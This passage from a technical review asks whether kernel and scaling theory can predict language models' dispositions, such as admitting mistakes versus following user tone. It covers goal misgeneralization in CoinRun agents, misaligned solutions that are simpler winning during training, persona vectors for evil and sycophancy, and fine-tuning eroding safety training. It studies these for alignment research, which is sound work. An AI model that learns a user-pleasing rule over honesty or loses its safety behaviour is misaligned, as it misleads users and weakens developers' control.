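A low average loss does put some limit on rare behavior. The expected excess over the best possible loss can't be negative in any context, so an average excess of ε allows an excess of at most ε/p on a fraction p of the tokens. In this example, a model with an average excess of 1 nat could have an excess of up to 100,000 nats on the admission token. To guarantee an excess below 3 nats on that token, the average loss would have to be within 0.00003 nats of the best possible. The loss on the training distribution guarantees nothing about situations that never occur in it.

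Experiments that vary only the random seed show that this is more than a problem of arithmetic. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) took a language model with half a billion parameters, reset its last attention layer and its output layer at random, and continued its training on news articles mixed with 10 percent multiple-choice exam questions. They repeated this with 80 seeds. The training losses varied, but their distribution had a single smooth peak, with no sign of two kinds of model. The exam scores, however, split into two groups. One group scored near zero because the models hadn't learned to answer in the required format, while the other did at least as well as guessing. The loss on the exam questions split too, so the two groups weren't an artifact of scoring answers as right or wrong.

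The split disappeared in a model three times as large, where every seed scored around chance or better. In another experiment, increasing the size had the opposite effect. Zhao and colleagues trained small networks from scratch to turn statements into questions, using examples that fit both the correct rule of English grammar and a cruder rule based on word order. On sentences where the rules disagree, networks with three layers mostly scored around 70 percent. With six layers, most seeds scored 100 percent and some scored zero, so the larger networks applied a rule more consistently, but the rule varied between seeds.

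Smooth loss curves can also hide sudden changes within a single training run. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied saved training stages of Pythia, a family of open language models, with ten seeds at each of five sizes. They tested, among other things, whether a model could continue a sequence that had already appeared in its input. Some of the smaller models never learned to do this. At the two largest sizes all ten did, but at different times, and in the run they examined closely, the probability of the right answer jumped between one saved stage and the next. Such jumps are compatible with a smooth power law for average loss. In the solvable model in *Neural Quadratic Forms* (2026), the network learns each feature in an abrupt step, but the average loss follows a power law if the step times are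 suitably spread.

These experiments measured capabilities and rules, not dispositions. The closest evidence on dispositions is still from Feng and colleagues, whose 20 models were about equally skilled but varied widely in how often they admitted failure. Those models were trained for reward rather than on a pretraining loss, but again the quantity that training improved was a poor predictor of candor.

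Solvable models are a poor guide to this kind of variation. As the model and dataset grow, the loss in the random-feature model approaches the same value for every random draw of features and data. That fits the single peak in the distribution of training losses, but not the two groups of exam scores.

### Which modes carry a disposition?

A defender of solvable models can reply that they predict more than average loss. The transfer functions describe each mode separately, before they are added up. If a disposition corresponds to a known combination of modes, the same equations predict when the model will acquire it, as they did for general candor in the toy model. They can also rule out some dispositions. *Coupled Scaling* (2026) points out that with a fixed kernel, any part of the target with eigenvalue zero stays unlearned however long training lasts, so a disposition that lay entirely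 in such modes could never appear.

The reply is right about the mathematics, which also helps explain rare behavior. Suppose a feature equals 1 on one token in 100,000 and 0 elsewhere, and overlaps with no other feature. Its eigenvalue is an average over all tokens, so it is 0.00001, and the model takes until time 230,000 to learn 90 percent of the mode. For a feature that is always on, the model reaches 90 percent at time 2.3. But if admitting a mistake shares features with something common, such as correcting a typo, the model could acquire much of the disposition far sooner. A safety researcher would like to know which of these is true for a given language model, but can't tell from average loss.

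Nobody appears to have measured which modes carry a disposition in a language model. The closest measurement is of grammatical features, in Lin's *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK* (2025). Lin computed the strongest modes of the tangent kernel for Gemma-3-270M, a small pretrained language model, on passages from simple stories. These modes matched grammatical features, such as parts of speech, better than a standard analysis of the model's activations did. Lin computed them after training, so they describe what the model had learned rather than predict it. In a much smaller network that learned modular addition (the arithmetic of a clock face), some of the relevant modes were present before training. Lin suggests that one could perhaps have used them to predict which features the network would use.

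Other researchers can follow the modes through training without knowing what the modes mean. Nikolaou, Scheunemann and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Reach*, found a way to measure which eigenvalues are driving learning at any moment that takes little compute. In small language models, learning moved from strong modes to weak ones, and larger models reached weaker modes than smaller ones did. Connecting a single mode to the meaning of a text would require inputs that isolate that mode, and Nikolaou and colleagues call finding such inputs an open problem. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) instead starts with patterns in the text and measures how strongly a model responds to each.

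A different kind of measurement has already shown when some dispositions appear. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) looked for directions that, when added to a model's activations, make it more evil, sycophantic, impolite or humorous. In OLMo-3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, such directions appeared within the first 0.22 percent of pretraining. They may have formed earlier, since the method needs a model that can already write coherent text. The evil direction reached its full effect early, while the humorous one had barely emerged by the end. Moskvoretskii and colleagues suggest that traits appear sooner if they are simple and common in the training text. This resembles how a kernel model learns strong modes first, but no one has calculated the eigenvalues for these traits.

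The scaling work has produced tested predictions of average loss, on images and now on small language models, but it offers only an analogy for dispositions because it doesn't connect modes to behavior. Someone could try to make that connection with OLMo-3, whose developers have published its intermediate checkpoints. This would mean estimating the kernel at an early checkpoint, forecasting the order in which the model will pick up several traits that nobody has traced yet, and looking for those traits in later checkpoints. The test would be demanding because OLMo-3 is about 26 times the size of the model that Lin analyzed, and its kernel is unlikely to stay fixed through the rest of pretraining.

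## How a model chooses between two rules that fit the same training data

If two rules agree on every training example, the training loss can't show which of them a model has learned. In a kernel model, a formula determines the choice. The kernel, the training data and the penalty on large weights together fix exactly one output for every input, including inputs where the rules disagree. Of the general results about solvable models, this one bears most directly on dispositions. Honesty and pleasing the user may always call for the same reply in a chatbot's training, and its developers will want to know what it does when they call for different replies.

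### Splitting the credit

Suppose a developer trains a model to admit its mistakes, using coding conversations in which the user sounds doubtful whenever the model's answer is wrong and satisfied whenever it is right. Two rules fit these conversations perfectly. The mistake rule is to admit an error if the answer is wrong, and the doubt rule is to admit an error if the user sounds doubtful.

Write m = 1 for a wrong answer and −1 for a right one, and d = 1 for a doubtful user and −1 for a satisfied one. The target is 1 for admitting an error and −1 for standing by the answer. A user's tone is probably easier to detect than a bug, so let the model represent tone with strength 2 and correctness with strength 1. Its list of features is then (2d, m), and its output is

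f = 2d·w_d + m·w_m.

To fit the conversations with wrong answers, the weights must satisfy 2w_d + w_m = 1. The conversations with right answers give the same equation with the signs flipped. Many pairs of weights satisfy it, including (1/2, 0), the pure doubt rule, and (0, 1), the pure mistake rule. Gradient descent from zero ends at a mixture of the two, (2/5, 1/5), because every step adds a multiple of the training conversations' feature list, (2, 1), and so keeps w_d at twice w_m. This is also the solution with the smallest sum of squares. Tone then supplies 2 × 2/5 = 4/5 of the output and correctness supplies 1/5, in proportion to the squares of their strengths.

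When a user doubts a right answer, the output is 4/5 − 1/5 = 3/5. If any positive output counts as an admission, the model admits a mistake it didn't make. When a satisfied user has received a wrong answer, the output is −3/5, and the model doesn't admit its mistake. The kernel gives the same result without using the weights. A training conversation has a kernel value of 4 + 1 = 5 with itself and 4 − 1 = 3 with the doubted right answer, so the output is 3/5.

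### When training changes the features

The 4-to-1 split assumes a fixed kernel. To let the kernel change, replace each weight with a product of two, as in the very small deep linear network described earlier, and start all four numbers at 0.01. Each product now grows at a rate proportional to its own size and to the strength of its feature. By the time the product for correctness has grown by a factor E, the product for tone has grown by E². The model fits the training data when

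2 × 0.0001 × E² + 0.0001 × E = 1,

which gives E ≈ 70.5. Tone then supplies about 0.993 of the output and correctness about 0.007, so the output for a doubted right answer is about 0.99. The network has learned an almost pure doubt rule. Smaller starting values make the split even more lopsided.

In this case the fixed kernel predicts the right winner and only understates the margin, but it can also predict the wrong one. Suppose correctness shows up in five separate features of strength 1, such as a failed test and an error message, that always agree. A training conversation then has a kernel value of 4 + 5 = 9 with itself and 4 − 5 = −1 with a doubted right answer. The fixed kernel gives an output of −1/9, so the mistake rule narrowly wins. In the network of products, each of the five features still grows at the slower rate, and the output is about 0.93, so the other rule wins. Because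 a fixed kernel adds up many weak features, while this kind of feature learning favors the single strongest one, a forecast based on the starting kernel could get the disposition backwards.

### Adding counterexamples

If correctness is again represented by one feature, and the developer adds a conversation in which the user doubts a right answer and the model stands by it, the weights must also satisfy 2w_d − w_m = −1. Only w_d = 0 and w_m = 1 meet both conditions, so a single counterexample makes the model rely entirely on correctness. The model will now also admit a mistake to a satisfied user, although the training data contain no example of a satisfied user receiving a wrong answer. The network of products reaches the same solution.

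Rare counterexamples work more slowly. If they make up 2 percent of the conversations, the mistake rule is still the only one that fits everything, but the kernel model's output for a doubted right answer first climbs to about 0.5 by time 0.7 and doesn't fall below zero until time 7.4. Time again means the number of steps times the learning rate. If training stopped at time 3, the model would get 98 percent of its training conversations right and would confess falsely in the rest.

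Penalizing large weights has much the same effect as stopping training early. When 0.2 times the sum of squared weights is added to the average squared error, the output is 0.95 when a doubtful user has received a wrong answer and 0.19 when the answer was right. The model still follows the user's tone even though the training data contains counterexamples.

Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, work out how this happens when inputs have many dimensions. They divide each input into a core part, which determines the label, and a spurious part, which is only correlated with it. In a photograph of a boat, the boat is the core part and the blue background is the spurious part. To measure how much a model relies on the background, they replace the boat with an unrelated object, such as a truck, and test how strongly the output still varies with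 the original label. For linear regression, they derive a formula for this quantity in terms of the penalty, the true weights and the covariance of the data.

With more examples than dimensions, linear regression doesn't rely on the background on average, but adding a penalty makes it do so. Under some conditions on the data, the penalty that gives the lowest ordinary test loss is in a range where increasing the penalty increases reliance on the background. This is awkward for developers, who usually choose the penalty that gives the lowest test loss.

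The formula also includes a measure of how simple the background is, which anyone can compute before training: how much of the background's variation lies along a single direction. Bombari and Mondelli tested it on boats and trucks from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. They made the backgrounds less simple by varying amounts and trained linear and random-feature models on the results. The models relied on the background less as it became less simple, as the theory predicted.

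Real networks often pick up spurious features even without a penalty, and the random-feature model may explain why. Bombari and Mondelli proved that a very wide random-feature model behaves like linear regression with a penalty, even when the developer sets none. The size of this hidden penalty depends on the nonlinear function inside the model. In their experiments, it was about 0.05 for one common function, and the model relied on the spurious feature. For a nearly linear function it was about 0.005, and the reliance almost disappeared. An ordinary two-layer network, trained on photographs and on colored digits, also relied on spurious features without a penalty, but Bombari and Mondelli compared only the general pattern of those results with the theory, not the numbers.

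### Error on a different distribution

A more general formula comes from Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Kernel Regression*. It gives the average error of kernel regression for any kernel, when the test inputs come from a different distribution than the training inputs. After P training examples, the average prediction contains each mode of the target multiplied by

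Pλ/(Pλ + κ),

where λ is the mode's eigenvalue and κ depends on the penalty and on how much remains to be learned. Strong modes reach their full size with few examples, as in the calculation of scaling laws. What matters here is that a mode has a value on every input, including inputs that never occur in training.

Without counterexamples, the honesty example has only one mode that training can affect, (4d + m)/5. It equals 1 or −1 on every training conversation but 3/5 on a doubted right answer. More conversations of the same kind would not change the 3/5, because they never vary in the direction that separates the two rules. Canatar and colleagues found the same in linear regression, where some error remains however large the dataset if the target depends on a direction in which the training inputs don't vary.

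The formula doesn't identify which rule the developer intended. The squared error on a doubted right answer is (3/5 + 1)² = 2.56 if the developer wanted the mistake rule, but (3/5 − 1)² = 0.16 if the developer wanted the doubt rule.

To test the formula, Canatar and colleagues used it to find mixtures of a thousand handwritten 8s and 9s on which it predicted unusually low or unusually high error. They then trained networks with 2,000 hidden units per layer, and the errors followed the calculated curves for both kinds of mixture. This confirmed quantitative predictions for new distributions, but the mixtures only changed the proportions of the same thousand images, a much milder change than moving from code to medical advice. The theory also applies only while the network's kernel stays nearly fixed, and using it requires knowing the test distribution.

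### New combinations of familiar parts

A disposition often depends on several things, and a new situation may combine them in an unfamiliar way. In *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?*, Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024) studied kernel models on inputs made of distinct parts. They assumed that the kernel between two inputs depends only on how many parts they share. They proved that, on a new input, such a model can only add up a score for each familiar part and a score for each combination of parts that appeared together in training.

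The kernel model can't learn some dispositions at all. Suppose an assistant should share a file only with people on the file's team, and it has to infer the teams from examples. For a new pairing of person and file, the kernel model's output is a score for the person plus a score for the file. Say Ana and file A belong to one team, Ben and file B belong to another, and all four pairings are new. The outputs for Ana with A and Ben with B must have the same sum as the outputs for Ana with B and Ben with A, because both sums contain the same four scores. If a positive output means sharing, the same-team sum has to be positive and the cross-team sum negative, so no set of scores works. The model can learn to share more files with Ana or to share file B with more people, but it can't learn to match people with their own team's files.

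Even on tasks it can solve, a kernel model assigns some credit to features that are useless for new inputs. In one task, a model sees two symbols that stand for numbers and must output their sum. If every training pair contains a zero, the model can credit the result to the other symbol or to that particular pair. When the squared strengths are 0.4 for a symbol and 0.2 for a pair, the credit splits 2 to 1, as it did between tone and correctness. Only the symbol's share carries over to new pairs, so the model outputs two-thirds of their correct sum. If the training set includes every pair that contains any of four numbers averaging zero, the predicted fraction is eight-ninths.

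Lippl and Stachenfeld then trained three common types of image network, with pictures of digits or photographs in place of the symbols. For new pairs, the outputs were too small by a roughly constant factor, and larger training sets brought that factor closer to one. Placing two digits further apart in the image, which should make a network represent the pair less strongly, also brought the outputs closer to the correct sums. In the theory, it makes no difference whether a sum falls outside the range seen in training, but with four training numbers, the networks did worse on such sums.

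Lippl and Stachenfeld also tested models on a task with a shortcut. One part of the input indicates which of two other parts the model should use, but in the hardest version, that indicator alone predicts the right answer for two-thirds of the training data. Many kernel models relied on the indicator alone, memorized the exceptions and got every new case wrong. The image networks scored worse than chance on the hardest version and better than chance on easier ones, as Lippl and Stachenfeld had expected from the theory.

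These predictions were right about the direction of an effect, but Lippl and Stachenfeld acknowledge that they give no quantitative bounds for deep networks. The main experiments also used only tasks that an additive model can solve. The results therefore support the account of how networks split credit, but they don't show whether a deep network could learn the rule about teams, which a kernel model can't. Lippl and Stachenfeld expect that other ways of learning could overcome this limit.

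### Starved features

The calculations so far use squared error, but language models usually train on cross-entropy. With that loss, the error for an example is one minus the probability the model gives to the correct answer. When a strong feature raises that probability from 50 to 99 percent, the error falls from 0.5 to 0.01, so the example has only a fiftieth of its earlier effect on how the model learns every other feature. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this gradient starvation.

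*Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki et al., 2020) proves a version of this for networks with a fixed tangent kernel. The paper defines features and their strengths from the starting network's gradients on the labeled training data, so both can be measured before training. When two features overlap in the training examples, increasing the strength of the stronger one reduces the trained network's response to the weaker one. The honesty example behaves similarly with squared error. If tone had strength 3 instead of 2, correctness's share would fall from 1/5 to 1/10.

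The experiments tested a remedy rather than a prediction of which feature the network would rely on. Pezeshki and colleagues replaced the penalty on large weights with one on large outputs, which keeps the model from becoming so confident about an example that the example stops affecting training. In one experiment, a network had to separate the digits 0 to 4 from the digits 5 to 9. The digits' colors agreed with the labels 80 to 90 percent of the time in training but only 10 percent in the test. Test accuracy was 23.7 percent with ordinary training and 68.4 percent with the new penalty, compared with 73 percent for a network trained on gray images. The network trained with the new penalty still learned to use color, since it did just as badly as the ordinary one on blank colored images. When the image also contained a digit, the shape usually outweighed the color.

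In another experiment, networks sorted photographs of celebrities by hair color, and blond men made up less than 1 percent of the training images. With the penalty, accuracy on the worst-scoring group rose from 40 to 83 percent, while average accuracy fell from 95 to 92. These figures somewhat overstate how well the method would work in practice. For the colored digits, Pezeshki and colleagues adjusted the settings with access to the test data, which they caution isn't possible in general. The methods they compared it with were also tuned this way. A developer who doesn't know that tone and correctness will stop going together has no such data for adjusting the penalty.

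Feature learning doesn't necessarily help a network learn the correct rule. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) analyzes a two-layer network whose features change freely during training. Each input is a long list of 1s and −1s. The correct label depends on whether the first two values differ, but the third value matches the label in most examples. The network learns this shortcut first, and then learns the correct rule much more slowly. If examples where the third value doesn't match the label are rare enough, the trained network is right on almost all inputs where the shortcut works and wrong on almost all the others. This happens even when there is enough data to learn the correct rule if the shortcut were absent.

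The proof requires the share of counterexamples to shrink toward zero as the inputs get longer. When the share stays constant, LaBonte and Muthukumar have preliminary evidence that the network eventually also learns the correct rule, in a separate group of neurons, without forgetting the shortcut. They also know in advance which rule is simpler, because the shortcut uses one value and the correct rule uses a product of two. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) ranks features by how much of the variance they explain, and proves that features that explain more have an advantage early in training. In a language model, nobody can directly tell whether honesty is simpler than agreeing with the user.

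A simpler rule can also win when it fits the data slightly worse. *You Are What You Eat* illustrates this with Bayesian inference, in which a learner weighs every possible setting of the parameters by how well it explains the data. In singular learning theory, a solution's score on n examples is roughly n times its loss plus a measure of its complexity times log n, and lower is better. If a misaligned solution has a loss 0.01 higher than an aligned one but a complexity lower by 10, it wins until there are about 9,100 examples. Gradient descent isn't Bayesian inference, so the example shows how such a preference could arise but doesn't establish that it does in a language model.

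### The agent that ran past the coin

The standard demonstration of a model choosing the wrong one of two rules uses the video game CoinRun. An agent starts at the left end of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin, its only source of reward. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall. When they moved the coin, the agents usually ran past it to the end of the level. The agents were still good at avoiding enemies, so they had kept their skills but applied them to the wrong objective.

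Such an agent still collects many coins by accident. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the coin in 59 percent of levels, but a script that only moved and jumped to the right got it in 55 percent. Identifying exactly which rule an agent has learned is also hard. Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable to test whether their agent was heading for the wall or just going right. It went through the wall all 114 times it got there. But the part of the system that estimates future reward gave its highest values just before the wall, so two parts of the same system had learned different rules.

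Placing the coin at random in just 2 percent of training levels greatly improved the agent's behavior, much as a few counterexamples did in the honesty example. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah et al., 2022) found that spreading the coins over the last fifth of each level was enough for the agent to handle coins anywhere. More variation was needed in a maze game, where Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a piece of cheese in the upper right corner. The agent kept heading for the corner until the cheese's position varied over quite a large area around it.

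Kernel theory can explain these results if going right is a stronger feature than the coin, but nobody had measured the strength of either. Langosco and colleagues expected agents to learn substitute objectives that are simpler than the intended one or give reward more often, and they inferred from the agent's behavior that going right "appears to be easier". If the agent had gone for the coin, the theory could have explained that too, by treating the coin as the stronger feature. They leave the question of which substitutes agents are most likely to learn to future work.

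In another of their experiments, they trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then made it choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89 percent of the time. Before training, someone could have computed the untrained network's kernel between the yellow line and each new object, and used it to predict whether the agent would follow color or shape. That prediction might have been wrong, because the agent's behavior determines which screens it trains on, and the kernel may change during training.

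### Measuring strength in a language model

The tests by Bombari and Mondelli, Canatar and colleagues, Lippl and Stachenfeld, and Pezeshki and colleagues all used images, and Lippl and Stachenfeld leave large language models for future work. Zhao and colleagues' experiment on forming questions posed this kind of choice in language, and networks trained from different seeds learned different rules. In the limit of infinite width, every seed gives the same kernel, so every network would learn the same rule. A forecast for a real network would therefore have to start from that network's own kernel.

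A developer could in principle use a pretrained language model to predict whether the fine-tuned model will respond to its own mistakes or to the user's tone. The developer would write pairs of prompts that differ in one respect and measure how much each difference lowers the kernel value in the pretrained model. In the honesty example, a training conversation has a kernel value of 5 with itself. Changing only whether the answer is correct lowers the value to 3, and changing only the user's tone lowers it to −3. These drops of 2 and 8 have the same 1-to-4 ratio as the credit. Anything that all the conversations have in common, such as being in English, adds the same amount to every value, so it doesn't affect the drops.

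The prediction would be least reliable if fine-tuning changed the kernel as much as training did in the network of products.

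## Whether fine-tuning is close enough to linear for the theory to apply

Fine-tuning starts from a network that can already do much of what its developers want, so it may need to move the parameters only a little. If that is right, the objection that solvable models contain no post-training loses much of its force. Close to the pretrained parameters θ₀, a smooth network is approximately linear in its parameters:

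f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)·(θ − θ₀).

The right-hand side is called the linearized model, and fitting it to new examples by squared error is kernel regression with the pretrained network's NTK. The one difference from the earlier examples is that the model already gives answers before the fitting, and the kernel carries over corrections to them. Suppose a pretrained model scores 0.4 for admitting a coding mistake and 0.3 for admitting a medical one, and the kernel values are 2 and 1, as in the toy model. Raising the coding score to 1 is a correction of 0.6. The ratio of the kernel values is one half, so half of the correction carries over and the medical score rises by 0.3 to 0.6.

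This works if the outputs change in proportion to the parameters and the gradients stay about the same throughout training. Both conditions are measurable.

### Replacing fine-tuning with kernel regression

*A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi, Wettig and colleagues, 2022) measured both conditions in RoBERTa-base, a small language model that fills in missing words. The experiments covered 14 classification tasks, with 16 or 64 training examples per class. To classify a movie review, for example, the model reads the review followed by "It was" and a blank, and the label depends on whether "great" or "terrible" gets the higher probability. The researchers fine-tuned the model on each task, then ran kernel regression with the pretrained model's gradients and compared the two methods' accuracies.

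On one set of movie reviews, with 16 examples per class, fine-tuning reached 89.0 percent accuracy and the kernel reached 88.3. On sorting questions by type, fine-tuning reached 80.3 percent and the kernel only 56.0. The kernel consistently reached at least 90 percent of the fine-tuned accuracy on 12 tasks, and on 8 of those the training also looked linear.

The standard for "linear" was lenient, though. The linearized model had to achieve at least half of fine-tuning's improvement, and the average relative change in the kernel's entries had to stay below 2, so a typical entry could nearly triple. Malladi and colleagues chose these thresholds by hand and urge readers to check the underlying numbers.

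They also prove that fine-tuning becomes linear in the limit of wide networks if, given a suitable prompt, the pretrained networks' errors on the task approach zero with width before any fine-tuning. This is because such networks have little left to learn. The theorem fits the failure on question types, where the prompt was just a colon and gave little indication of the task. The theorem also suggests that the kernel should work better for a disposition the model can already express when asked than for one that is new to it.

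Malladi and colleagues used the kernel to predict accuracy on more examples of the same task. Someone could also apply the method to medical prompts after training on coding prompts, but they didn't test anything like that.

Developers could also try to make fine-tuning more linear. In *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) penalize the squared distance from the pretrained parameters. They prove a bound on how far the fine-tuned outputs can be from those of the linearized model, under assumptions about how quickly the outputs and gradients change near the starting point. They tested the idea on RoBERTa-base with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses less compute by training small matrices added to the network.

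On movie reviews, the average divergence between the two models' predictions was 0.54 without the penalty, roughly what it would be if one model gave an answer a probability of 100 percent and the other gave it 58 percent. The strongest penalty reduced the divergence to 0.32 but also lowered accuracy from 91.6 to 89.3 percent. A mild penalty gave the best accuracy, 93.0 percent, but the divergence was 0.56, so training was no more linear than without the penalty. The results were better on a grammar task, where a fairly strong penalty cut the divergence from 0.21 to 0.14 with almost no loss of accuracy.

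Rahimi Afzal and colleagues then tried to forecast performance before training. They calculated the kernel on 32 examples and took its condition number, which is the ratio of its largest to its smallest eigenvalue after adding a small constant to both. For one choice of trained weights, this number fell from 2,320 on the grammar task to about 10 on a large set of movie reviews, while accuracy rose from 73 to 89 percent. The two other datasets fell in between, with accuracy again higher where the condition number was lower. However, when they varied which weights they trained on the same large set of reviews, the condition number ranged from about 10 to 5,899 while accuracy stayed at about 89.5 percent. The condition number seems to indicate which tasks are hard, and calculating it takes little compute, but they used it to forecast loss and accuracy, not any disposition.

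### Preference training and reinforcement learning

Classification is very different from the training developers use to shape a chatbot's behavior. One common method, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains on pairs of replies to the same prompt and makes the preferred reply more likely relative to the rejected one. Surprisingly, both replies often become less likely. *MaPPO* (2025) summarizes several explanations, some based on the average DPO gradient. Ren and Danica Sutherland proposed another in 2025, based on the one-step influence formula.

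Their explanation starts with what happens when training lowers the probability of a reply. Each reply has a score, and its probability is proportional to the exponential of that score. Suppose that after a coding mistake a model changes the subject 60 percent of the time, admits the mistake 25 percent of the time, denies it 0.1 percent of the time, and otherwise says something else. A gradient step of size 1 against the denial lowers its score by 0.999 and raises every other score by that reply's own probability. Changing the subject is the most likely reply, so its score rises the most. Its probability increases to 69 percent, while the probability of an admission falls to 20 percent, even though the step targeted only the denial.

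If the denial had instead started at 30 percent, with the other replies in the same proportions as before, the probability of an admission would have risen slightly, from 17.5 to 18.7 percent. The harm comes from lowering the probability of a reply that is already rare. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. Ren points out that it gets stronger late in DPO training, when the rejected replies have become very unlikely. In his experiments, the model's confidence in most replies fell much faster than in ordinary supervised fine-tuning at the same learning rate.

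DPO also pushes the preferred reply up, which in this four-reply example would more than make up for the loss. But in a language model the two replies are sequences that soon diverge, so most of their tokens have different contexts. How much a push in one context affects another then depends on the kernel between them, and the two pushes need not cancel.

*Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reproduces a similar effect in multiclass logistic regression, a classifier whose scores are linear in its weights, so even a very simple model can capture this part of post-training. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) applies the influence formula to models that take both images and text, and traces the problem to rejected answers to which the model already gives low probability. The effect concerns how likely particular replies are, which is closer to a disposition than accuracy is. It also suggests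 that training against denials the model rarely makes could leave it less candid, which developers can check. But experimenters had noticed the falling probabilities before Ren and Sutherland explained them, and nobody in this work predicted how often a model would admit a mistake.

*Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (Tomihari, 2026) applies a similar analysis to reinforcement learning. It splits the kernel between two contexts into two parts. One is the dot product of the features that the network feeds into its output layer in each context, and the other depends on how training changes those features. If the dot products are never negative, the effect of the first part is that rewarding a token in one context raises that token more than any other in every context. Since the model usually samples tokens it already favors, rewarding them makes it more confident.

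The condition on the dot products is easy to check. Among samples from Pythia-2.8B, the cosine similarity between features averaged 0.61 and never fell below 0.25. Tomihari trained this model to follow instructions, then applied reinforcement learning using an existing reward model. The distribution over the first token of a reply narrowed steadily during training, and the replies became more alike in meaning and style.

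A model's tendency to vary its replies is arguably a disposition, so this result comes closer to predicting one than anything else in these kernel accounts. But it predicts only the direction of the change, and researchers already knew that reinforcement learning reduces diversity. The proof also covers only the first part of the kernel, and the second part could counteract the effect.

### What pretraining does to the kernel

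These accounts all measure the pretrained kernel without asking how it came about. Lauditi, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2025), in *Transfer Learning in Infinite Width Feature Learning Networks*, calculate it for networks that are infinitely wide but still learn features. In their simplest case, a two-layer linear network trains on a source task whose target varies along a single direction β, a vector of length 1. Before pretraining, the kernel treats all directions equally. With unlimited source data, pretraining turns it into

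K(x', x) ∝ x'·x + χ(β·x')(β·x),

where χ measures how strongly the network has learned features. The extra term is a spike. It leaves the kernel as it was in most directions but multiplies its strength along β by 1 + χ.

Lauditi and colleagues then freeze these features and train a new output layer on a target task. Let α be the alignment between the two tasks' directions, which is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are unrelated, and let ν be the number of target examples divided by the number of input dimensions. When ν is below 1, the test loss, as a share of what it would be with no training at all, is

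(1 − ν) × [1 − α²(1 − 1/(1 + χν)²)].

With half as many examples as dimensions and no pretraining, the loss is 0.5. With χ = 2, it falls to 0.125 if the tasks are the same, but only to about 0.41 if α is 0.5.

The formula contains α² rather than α, so pretraining helps as much when the new target is the exact opposite of the old one as when the two are identical. The spike makes a direction easier to learn without favoring either sign. If language models behaved like this, pretraining on many stories about people owning up to mistakes would make it as easy to teach concealment as candor. The comparison is loose because the output layer in Lauditi and colleagues' model starts from scratch, whereas a language model keeps its output layer and its existing tendency toward one sign.

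Transfer can also hurt performance. If source data are scarce, the kernel gains a second spike along a random direction, and the network can do worse than one without pretraining. Extremely strong feature learning reduces the kernel to a single direction. With plenty of source data, the loss is then 1 − α² regardless of the number of target examples. At α = 0.5, the loss is 0.75, compared with 0.5 without pretraining.

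Lauditi and colleagues compared the theory with two-layer networks of 20,000 hidden units. They pretrained the networks on 10,000 photographs from two classes, then trained them on 200 from two others. Pretraining lowered the test loss at every strength of feature learning they tried, and the calculated losses matched the measured ones well. In experiments on polynomials, pretraining on a linear function helped the network learn a quadratic one, but pretraining on a fifth-degree polynomial did not. Stronger feature learning on the new task sped up early progress but made the network forget more of the old task. These experiments tested predictions of loss in networks far simpler than a language model.

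### Distorted features

A slightly richer solvable model can describe that kind of forgetting, which a fixed kernel can't. In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022), Ananya Kumar and colleagues used a two-layer linear network to study what fine-tuning does to pretrained features. They compared fine-tuning with linear probing, which freezes the features and trains only a new output layer. Fine-tuning, which can adjust every layer, does better on inputs from the training distribution but can do worse when the test inputs are very different.

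A tiny network shows why. Suppose pretraining has produced a single feature with one weight for coding mistakes and one for medical mistakes, both equal to 1, so the feature equals 1 for either kind of mistake. A new output weight v starts at 0, and the network trains on a coding mistake with target 1. Linear probing, which trains only v, raises it to 1. The output for a medical mistake is then also 1, so the trained response generalizes fully.

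Fine-tuning also adjusts the coding weight. Training ends with v at about 0.79 and the coding weight at about 1.27, which multiply to 1. The medical weight hasn't changed, because the training data contained no medical mistakes, so the output for a medical mistake is only about 0.79. In general, fine-tuning changes the features of inputs like the training examples but leaves those of other inputs mostly as they were, so the new output layer no longer fits the other inputs' features.

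This happens however small the learning rate is. A forecast from the starting kernel would miss it, because the kernel values are all 1 at the start and imply an output of 1 for the medical mistake. One remedy that follows from the analysis is to train the output layer first and then fine-tune the whole network. In the tiny network, the error is zero after the first stage, so the second stage causes no distortion. Kumar and colleagues found that this method was more accurate than ordinary fine-tuning on real networks, both on and off the training distribution.

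This result is a useful constraint because the solvable model identifies a cause that researchers can check before training, a new output layer that doesn't yet fit the pretrained features. The model also predicts which inputs the network will do worse on, and experiments on real networks agree. The prediction is about accuracy rather than dispositions and gives only the direction of the effect, but it applies to inputs unlike the training data, which is where dispositions matter.

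The remedy may not carry over to the post-training of chatbots, which normally keeps the output layer from pretraining. Tomihari tested a version for reinforcement learning that trains the output layer alone before the rest of the network. Rewards rose faster, but the features changed about as much as they did without the extra stage, so reduced distortion doesn't explain the benefit.

### Curvature and the loss of safety training

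The most direct challenge to the linear picture concerns safety. Fine-tuning a chatbot on harmless data, such as math problems, can make it more willing to answer harmful requests. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, argue that the usual protection against this is bound to fail. The protection assumes that safety depends on only a few directions in parameter space, which developers can find and remove from the fine-tuning updates. A model has so many parameters that an update for an unrelated task should barely move it along those directions anyway.

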